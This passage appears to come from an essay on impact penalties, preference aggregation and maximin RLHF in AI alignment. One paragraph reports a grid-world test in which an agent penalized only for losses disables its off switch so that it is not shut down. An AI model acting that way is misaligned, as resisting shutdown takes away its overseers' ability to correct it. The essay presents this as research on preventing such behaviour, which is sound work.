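Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting by resetting the baseline after every action. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back on the conveyor belt counts as damage. But resetting also removes the agent's reason to prevent delayed harm from its own earlier actions. Suppose the agent opens a door on its way to the shops, and the wind will blow a vase over unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the breakage no longer counts as a change. The designer can reduce this problem by having the agent predict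 the later effects of each action before taking it. The agent then counts the broken vase against opening the door, but it still gets no credit for closing the door. It would close the door if the baseline were inaction from the start. A baseline that handles both the door and the conveyor belt correctly has to distinguish offsetting that repairs the agent's damage from offsetting that undoes what the agent was meant to achieve.

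Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli combined stepwise inaction with a different penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their agent had a main goal and a set of other goals that it might have been given. Before each action, it estimated how much the action would change its ability to achieve each of the others compared with doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to

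Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is what the agent could achieve on goal i from state s, a is the action and ∅ is doing nothing. The agent needs no list of what people value. Turner and colleagues used randomly generated goals, on the theory that an action that greatly changes what the agent can achieve on these probably affects people too.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. In one test, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled its off switch. Disabling the switch lets the agent achieve more than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. The version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, while the full version left it alone. The loss rule would need a similar penalty on gains in power to stop an agent from seeking them, unless the gain immediately lowered somebody's welfare.

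All these experiments used small grid worlds. Later in 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to SafeLife, a much larger set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, and found that a single random extra goal prevented many side effects while only modestly reducing task performance. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review such proposals and call for research to ensure that low impact helps make AI safe.

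### People who object to what happens to others

The values an agent protects could also be the preferences of particular people. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In a later version, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain as if the AI would follow the wishes of one person chosen by lottery should they fail to agree.

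This arrangement rewards people who want to hurt others. Suppose one of ten people would use a win to make everyone else lose 100 points. Each of the others then expects to lose 10 points to him if the talks fail, and will concede almost that much to avoid it. If he wanted them to lose only 10 points each, each would concede no more than 1. Rawls objected to the same kind of threat advantage in Braithwaite's theory of bargaining.

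Allowing only Pareto improvements on a world without the AI would remove the threat, because each person could veto anything that hurt her. But some people care deeply about what happens to others. Suppose a believer thinks a powerful AI would have a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no AI than one that didn't. A heretic would rather have no AI than one that punished her. Whatever the AI does, one of them prefers the world without it, so these two people are enough to rule out every action, however much billions of others would gain. The AI could offer the believer a better life in return for his agreement, but he may think nothing could make up for leaving heretics unpunished.

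A designer might change the baseline to a world in which the AI exists but never acts. The believer would then have less to complain about, since that AI doesn't punish anyone either. But another believer might not regard a permanently idle machine as an agent with duties. He would prefer the idle machine to an active one that spared the heretic, so the veto would return.

The designer might instead ignore hostile preferences. Harsanyi thought that a utilitarian should exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. But people can deadlock without malice. Suppose builders in ancient Egypt took the stones of one temple to build another, which later collapsed. One person today believes that anyone who can rebuild the first temple from those stones must do so, and another believes the same about the second. Each would rather have no AI than one that neglected this duty. Neither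 wants to hurt anyone, and almost everyone else would accept either temple, but the AI can't satisfy both people.

The loss rule ends in the same deadlock if the AI can shut down. If the AI has to act, and the believer loses 60 points when the heretic goes free while the heretic loses 50 when punished, the rule requires the AI to punish the heretic.

The result depends on whether the points measure welfare or preferences. A man can strongly prefer that a stranger suffer, even if his own life would be little worse when she doesn't. If her freedom causes him only 2 points of distress, the rule protects her. But an agent that learns from what people say and choose mostly observes their preferences, so it would have to work out how much of the believer's 60 is a loss of welfare. Another safeguard would be to give people special influence over which preferences about themselves the AI adopts.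 The heretic could then reject the demand for her punishment, though this wouldn't settle the dispute over the stones.

### Training language models for the worst-served group

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. They usually fit one reward model to everyone's choices. Shapira, Xiong and Singh warn in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that this compresses people's judgments into a "majoritarian compromise" and can marginalize minority views.

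Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an alternative in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They sorted people into groups with similar preferences, fitted a reward model to each group and trained the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the minority groups' win rates by more than 33% over ordinary RLHF without lowering the majority's.

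The method uses levels of reward rather than gains. *Projection Optimization* (2025) defines the objective as the lowest expected reward among the groups, minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't measure what any one group has gained or lost.

But reward models learned from choices between pairs of answers have no natural zero. They predict a group's choice from the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding 5 to all of that group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, though it can change which group has the lowest reward.

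| Expected reward | Majority | Minority | Lowest level | Smallest gain | Minority, with 5 added | Lowest level, with 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| M | 6.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 8 | 6.2 |
| N | 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The level rule selects M, but switches to N if the developer adds 5 to the minority's rewards. The rule that maximizes the smallest gain over the reference model selects N either way. Choices between pairs are therefore enough for a rule about gains (if one unit of reward means the same for both groups), but not for a rule about levels. A developer who wants to use levels has to decide separately which answers leave the two groups equally well served.

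In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues minimize the largest training error of any group, without using a separate reward model. In the version based on direct preference optimization, a group's error falls as the new model favors that group's preferred answers more than the reference model does. A copy of the reference model has an error of ln 2, about 0.69, for every group. Since all groups start with the same error, minimizing the largest error is the same as maximizing the smallest improvement. But this equal start comes from the formula and would hold even if the reference model served one group far better than another.

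*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that models at this stage tend to overfit to majority behavior, so a reference model may inherit a bias toward the majority. It builds separate reference models for majority and minority users to address this. Measuring gains from a single biased model would preserve the majority's initial advantage, as it did for the speakers with the common accent.

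Later work has dealt more with the practical weaknesses of maximin training than with its baseline. If a group has supplied little data, its reward model is unreliable, and that group may be the one that most needs protection. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that such imbalances significantly harm MaxMin-RLHF. Its own method learns traits that the groups share, so data from one group also improve the estimates for another. This method did better than MaxMin-RLHF in almost all of the paper's experiments.

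Concentrating on one group can also waste information about the rest. According to *APPA* (2026), both MaxMin-RLHF and the method of Ramesh and colleagues base each update on the worst-served group alone. *APPA* gives every group some weight at each step, adjusts the weights during training, and reports better results for both the average and the worst-served group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had already tested weights that adapted to how well the model had served each group so far. These weights produced the most equal results and competitive scores for the lowest group. The test used a small, 2-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions from an international opinion survey, and satisfying several groups at once may have been easier in that setting than it would be in open conversation.

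Other researchers focus on average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They argue that satisfying users on average is a minimal requirement, and that common training methods don't guarantee even that. But a method can do well on average and still neglect a group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether such guarantees can hold for many overlapping groups at once.

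A developer may not want to commit to any of these rules. Shapira and colleagues describe how to build a small portfolio of models so that at least one is close to the best under each of a wide range of rules, from maximizing the average to protecting the worst-served. People can then compare what the models do before choosing one. They still have to decide which groups to count, because a model that serves the average user in every country well may serve a religious minority badly in each country.

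### Models that prefer inaction

Training on human preferences can also affect the baseline that a language model seems to use when it gives moral advice. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave the same moral dilemmas to people and to language models, including GPT-4o. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, endorsing inaction more often when acting would cause some harm but lead to a better overall result. The bias also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

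The preference for inaction resembles that of Baron's participants who would not give a child a vaccine that was safer than the flu, and the loss rule supports neither preference.

Most of the models had a second bias, which people didn't share: a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. If someone asks whether to report a colleague, "no" means staying silent, but if she asks whether to stay silent, "no" means reporting him. The models' advice could therefore reverse when only the wording changed. No baseline can justify that, because rewording a question doesn't change what anyone would lose.

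Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without the fine-tuning that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that this fine-tuning probably causes both biases. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer can test a newer model for the biases by asking about each dilemma in both wordings, and by swapping which option counts as doing nothing.
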